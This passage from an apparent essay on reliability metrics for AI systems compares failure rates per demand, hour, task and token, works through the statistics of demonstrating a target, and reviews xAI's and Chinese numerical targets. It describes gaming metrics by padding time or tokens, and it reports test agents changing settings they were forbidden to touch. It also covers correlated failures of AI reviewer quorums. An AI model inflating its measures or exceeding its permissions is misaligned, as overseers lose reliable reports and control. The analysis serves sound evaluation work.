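The per-demand column is meant for low-demand mode. At that mode's ceiling of one demand a year, a failure probability of 0.1 means one hazardous event in about ten years. At 40 demands an hour, it means 35,000 a year. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the standard's distinction between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary". That criticism matters for a function with one or two demands a year, but the chat service is far above the boundary, since even a person who has one conversation a year makes ten demands.

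Engineers can still use a probability per demand if they calculate the limit from the demand rate, as Lundteigen and colleagues do. With 10⁻⁵ tolerable events per hour and 40 demands per hour, the limit is again 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The error is applying the table's 0.1 at a demand rate it was not meant for.

A narrower definition of the function brings the two columns closer. Suppose the function is to respond safely when a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI found such signs in 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000. At 40 queries an hour, one such demand arrives every 50 conversation-hours on average. The hourly limit for SIL 1 then permits a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, which is 200 times stricter than the table's 0.1. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, the October 2025 model gave undesired responses in 9 percent of cases involving self-harm and suicide.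 If that were the rate in real use, and every undesired response counted as a dangerous failure, the model would meet the table's per-demand limit for SIL 1 but exceed the hourly limit by a factor of 180.

For someone who uses ChatGPT for about an hour a week, this function would receive an average of one demand a year, which counts as low-demand mode. At the table's limit of 0.1, that person could expect a bad response once in ten years. An owner might accept that rate for a single plant. Across a hypothetical one million such users, it would mean 100,000 bad responses a year.

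### Two agents doing the same jobs

The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two invented agents do the same jobs. Agent A fails on 1 percent of them and needs 10 minutes and 50,000 tokens per job. Agent B fails on 3 percent and needs 60 minutes and 300,000 tokens per job.

| Failures | Agent A | Agent B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 tasks | 1 | 3 | A |
| Per 100 agent-hours | 6 | 3 | B |
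| Per 10 million tokens | 2 | 1 | B |

B fails three times as often as A per task but uses six times as many hours and tokens, so it has a lower failure rate per hour and per token. The same is true for any other unit of which B uses more than three times as much as A. A limit of 2 failures per 100 tasks would admit A and reject B, while a limit of 4 failures per 100 agent-hours would admit B and reject A.

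A customer with 1,000 jobs has no reason to choose B. A would finish them in 167 agent-hours with 10 failures, while B would take 1,000 agent-hours and have 30 failures. B's lower hourly failure rate is misleading here because the number of jobs is fixed and the number of hours depends on the agent.

The hourly rate would be useful if the hours were fixed instead. A supervisor who watches one agent for an eight-hour shift handles an average of 0.48 failures if the agent is A and 0.24 if it is B, although A completes 48 jobs in that time and B completes eight. If the agents monitor a computer network around the clock, both are on duty for the same number of hours, and a "task" may be just an arbitrary slice of the day.

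Records of driverless cars contain a real reversal. Pan and colleagues analyzed reports of test cars leaving autonomous mode, called disengagements, on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements in fewer than 100,000 miles. Miles are the better denominator for this comparison, but disengagements are still a weak numerator, because they are not crashes and depend partly on the test driver. Dangerous driving that no one interrupts does not count, so a company with cautious test drivers can look worse than one with inattentive drivers.

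### Better scores without better systems

A developer can sometimes meet a target set in one unit by having the system use more of that unit. The next table shows three changes to Agent A. After each change, it still fails on 10 of every 1,000 jobs.

| Change to Agent A | Rate that improves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| It waits 50 minutes before handing over each result | Failures per 100 agent-hours | 6 | 1 |
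| It writes 250,000 unnecessary tokens per job | Failures per 10 million tokens | 2 | 0.33 |
| Its developer reports each job as ten tasks, one of which fails if the job fails | Failures per 100 tasks | 1 | 0.1 |

A developer can make these changes without intending to lower the measured failure rate, for example by adding a slow approval step, switching to a model that reasons at greater length, or splitting jobs into smaller tasks to find out where they go wrong. Extra time and tokens can make an agent more reliable if it uses them to check its work. The failure rate per hour falls whether or not the checking works, but the rate per job falls only if it does.

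Testers can remove the reward for slowness by setting a time limit. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests whether agents can repair a system with planted faults and requires them to declare when they have finished. In 325 of 3,000 trials, the agent used up its hour or its allotted steps without declaring that it had finished. It had repaired the system in eight of those trials, and the other 317 count as failures. Leaving out all 325 would have lowered the failure rate from 65 to 61 percent. The scoring also penalizes careless shortcuts. In 448 failures, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change.

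Hours of human work are another safeguard, because they are set by the job and an agent cannot inflate them. If a person needs two hours for each of the jobs above, A fails 0.5 times per 100 hours of human work and B fails 1.5 times, so the ranking is the same as it is per job.

### How much testing a target requires

A target is of little use if no one can show that a system meets it. Suppose a system handles n independent queries without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or nearly e^(−np). This chance is 5 percent when np is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is

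p ≤ 3 / n

A tester therefore needs 30,000 queries without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per query. The next table applies the rule to the chat service with 40 queries an hour.

| Target | Queries needed without a failure | Conversation-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per query (SIL 1, each query a demand) | 30 | 45 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ per query | 30,000 | 750 |
| 10⁻⁵ per conversation-hour (SIL 1, hourly) | 12 million | 300,000 |
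| 10⁻⁹ per conversation-hour (catastrophic failures in aviation) | 120 billion | 3 billion |

One person could check the per-demand version of SIL 1 before lunch, while the hourly version would take 34 years of continuous conversation.

These are the smallest possible tests, and a system that barely meets its target will usually fail them. If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁴, a test of 30,000 queries will produce at least one failure 95 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of no failures, the system needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target. A tester who accepts one failure needs about 47,000 queries to support the same bound.

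The queries counted also have to be independent. Xingyu Zhao warns that dependence can make 2,000 responses equivalent to far fewer independent trials. With no failures in 2,000 independent responses, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.15 percent. If the responses came from conversations of ten queries with a correlation of 0.25 between outcomes, they would count as about 615 independent responses, and the bound would rise to roughly 0.5 percent. The tester can't estimate this correlation from a record without failures, so they have to take the value from other systems or assume one.

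If disengagements in the California records were independent and each company's rate followed a steady trend, the monthly counts would vary only as much as a Poisson model predicts. Pan and colleagues found about twice that variance for Waymo and three times that for Pony AI. Waymo's 2.7 million miles therefore contain about as much information as 1.3 million independent miles. Waymo's disengagement rate per mile fell by about 2 percent a month, which looked like weak evidence of progress under the Poisson model. After correcting for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from zero.

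### Do parallel hours count?

A single conversation would take about 340,000 years to accumulate three billion hours. A service running a million conversations at once would accumulate them in 3,000 hours, or about four months. Whether the parallel hours provide the same evidence as one long conversation depends on what causes the failures.

If failures come from unusual inputs, and users send their inputs independently, a million conversations in one hour are as informative as one conversation that lasts a million hours. Aviation similarly pools the flight hours of a whole fleet, because a pump that wears out on one airplane does not usually wear out the pumps on the others.

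Copies of an AI system share a model, software and often data sources, so one fault can affect them all. Lohn contrasts this with human operators, whose differences give some protection against an entire workforce failing in the same way. But testing one copy thoroughly also provides information about every other copy.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) measures how a shared fault affects three AI reviewers who decide by majority vote, using 450 unsafe tasks for each type of fault. The share of tasks on which the vote failed rose from 0.4 to 99.6 percent when a fault corrupted what the reviewers observed, and from 0.2 to 82 percent when the fault was in their computations.

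When the observation fault was present, the reviewers' errors were almost independent. One reviewer erred on 92.7 percent of tasks and another on 95.8 percent. Both erred on 88.4 percent, compared with the 88.8 percent expected under independence. They failed together because the fault made each of them likely to fail. A test run without the fault could have missed this danger no matter how many reviewers it included.

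Likewise, a million parallel conversations sample a million sets of inputs in one hour, but only one state of the shared software and data. For faults in the shared part, 3,000 hours of operation therefore count as 3,000 service hours of exposure, however many conversations are running. If these faults cause no failures in that time, the upper bound on their failure rate is 10⁻³ per service hour.

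A system can pass the test even when its true failure rate is far above the target. Suppose a shared fault occurs once in 10,000 service hours and makes every conversation fail once during that hour. The true rate is then 10⁻⁴ failures per conversation-hour, 100,000 times the target of 10⁻⁹. Yet the four-month test has a 74 percent chance of passing without a failure, because that is the chance that the fault does not occur in 3,000 hours.

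Parallel testing also misses failures that take time to develop. A million one-hour runs contain no information about what an agent does in its hundredth hour, when its memory may be full of old notes and mistakes.

### Rules for choosing a unit

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, choose the unit according to the part of the system under study. For a whole AI system they suggest cycles of use instead of calendar time, because an unused system has no opportunity to fail. For an algorithm inside a system they suggest the number of calls to it, and for a driverless car the number of miles. This advice doesn't settle the unit for a chat service, where a cycle of use could be a query or a conversation.

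Some of the same researchers later argued, in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025), that a time component may be less meaningful for generative AI, and that its error rate on the required task is a better measure. That measure suits a chatbot that writes a piece of code on request, but it works less well for an agent that monitors a network all day, because that work has no natural end.

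Xingyu Zhao bases the unit on the service the user needs. A single query can be the unit for a tool that sorts messages into categories, but a customer with a billing dispute needs the whole dispute resolved, which may take several queries. In his example, the conversation begins with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is transferred to a person, or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a preset length limit. The operator also has to decide in advance whether a transfer counts as a success. Fixed boundaries make it harder to improve a score by splitting conversations.

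Zhao attaches a statistical test to this unit. In his hypothetical target, the operator accepts the service only if the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5 percent per conversation. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 120 independent conversations without a serious failure. He does not recommend the figure for real services.

Insurance actuaries use a more quantitative rule, which is that exposure should be proportional to expected loss. Insurers often base premiums for workplace injuries on payroll, because a company with twice the payroll can expect roughly twice the losses, other things being equal. AI developers can measure whether doubling the number of queries doubles the failures. If it does, queries are a suitable unit. Miles fail this test for drivers who travel very different distances, so crash rates per mile are biased against low-mileage drivers.

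Proportionality alone would not have prevented the reversal between the two agents. If Agent A does twice as many jobs, its hours, tokens and expected failures all double, and the same is true of Agent B. Jobs, hours and tokens therefore all pass the actuaries' test for each agent separately. They rank the agents differently because A does six jobs an hour and B does one. A unit for comparing systems must also represent the same amount of useful work for each system, and developers should not be able to inflate it.

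No unit satisfies every requirement. The next table gives the strongest case for each one and its main weakness.

| Unit | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Comparing answers of similar length | Extra text lowers the rate |
| Query | Services where users act on each answer separately | Long answers have more chances to be wrong |
| Conversation | Services where a user brings one problem, or where one leak does all the damage | The result depends on where a conversation begins and ends |
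| Agent task | Customers who need a fixed number of jobs done | Jobs differ in size, and developers can split them |
| Step | Finding out which actions go wrong and need a check | Agents take different numbers of steps to do the same job |
| Hour of human work | Comparing fast and slow agents on jobs of different sizes | An hour of human work can be easy for an agent in one field and hard in another |
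| Agent-hour | Staffing for supervision, and agents on continuous duty | Slow work and idle time lower the rate |
| Service hour | Risks to the public and faults shared by all users | The rate rises with the number of users even if the system stays the same |

### Does publishing the conversions solve the problem?

If developers publish the figures needed to convert between units, the choice of unit hardly matters for average failure counts in the use that the developer measured. If B's developer reports 3 failures per 100 agent-hours and adds that each job takes an hour, a customer can calculate that 3 percent of jobs fail. The same information for A gives 1 percent, which corrects the misleading ranking.

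But a regulator who has set a limit of 4 failures per 100 agent-hours will still reject A and admit B, whatever else their developers publish. The reversal disappears only if the regulator also converts the limit into a separate hourly figure for each agent, based on its speed, which amounts to setting a limit on failures per job.

The conversion can also fail for jobs of a different size. Agent A's 6 failures per 100 agent-hours suggest that it would fail on about 6 percent of jobs that take it an hour. That estimate is reasonable if failures build up steadily during the work. If A fails mainly by misunderstanding the request at the start, it will fail on about 1 percent of hour-long jobs, the same rate as for ten-minute jobs. The published averages are the same in both cases because they don't measure how the hazard changes within a task.

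Averages also leave out how failures cluster, so individual records are more useful than a list of conversion factors. Zhao recommends that developers preserve the boundaries and order of conversations and mark which ones share a user or an incident, as far as privacy permits. Pan and colleagues want each failure linked to the system's version and exposure. Analysts could then calculate the rate in the unit they need and check whether the conversion holds. Pan and colleagues report that exposure is rarely recorded for AI systems, and that no public collection of field records yet allows such calculations for agents.

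### Numerical targets in AI safety frameworks and rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published policies for managing severe risks from their models. One of them, Elon Musk's company xAI, has used numerical failure targets. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry in an internal test.
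- It must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The first limit is effectively a probability of failure on demand, where a restricted query is a demand on the model's safeguards and an answer is a failure. A rate of 0.05 would qualify for SIL 1 in the per-demand column, and 60 independent queries without an answer would demonstrate it. However, if attempts were independent, a person who kept asking a model exactly at the limit would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 tries.

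The meaning of the limit also depends on which queries count. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch objects that xAI doesn't specify whether the limit of 1 in 20 applies with or without jailbreaks. A model that easily meets the limit on plain requests could far exceed it on jailbreaks.

xAI removed both figures from the acceptance criteria in the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026. It now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, add a safety margin, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable (xAI, 2026). The criteria no longer specify what probability is acceptable or over what amount of use.

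*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, requires at least 90 percent of a generative AI model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed safety risks. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The unit is one output, and the permitted failure rate of 10 percent happens to equal the per-demand limit for SIL 1. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so users may see fewer failures if the service filters its outputs. How often users encounter a failure also depends on how closely the sampled outputs resemble those in normal use.

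xAI's former limits and the Chinese limit all apply to individual answers, and none is an hourly rate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in a definition that xAI quotes in its 2025 framework, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. The definition contains no probability or unit of exposure, but it requires the harm to arise from a single incident, so a thousand separate incidents that each killed one person would fall outside it.
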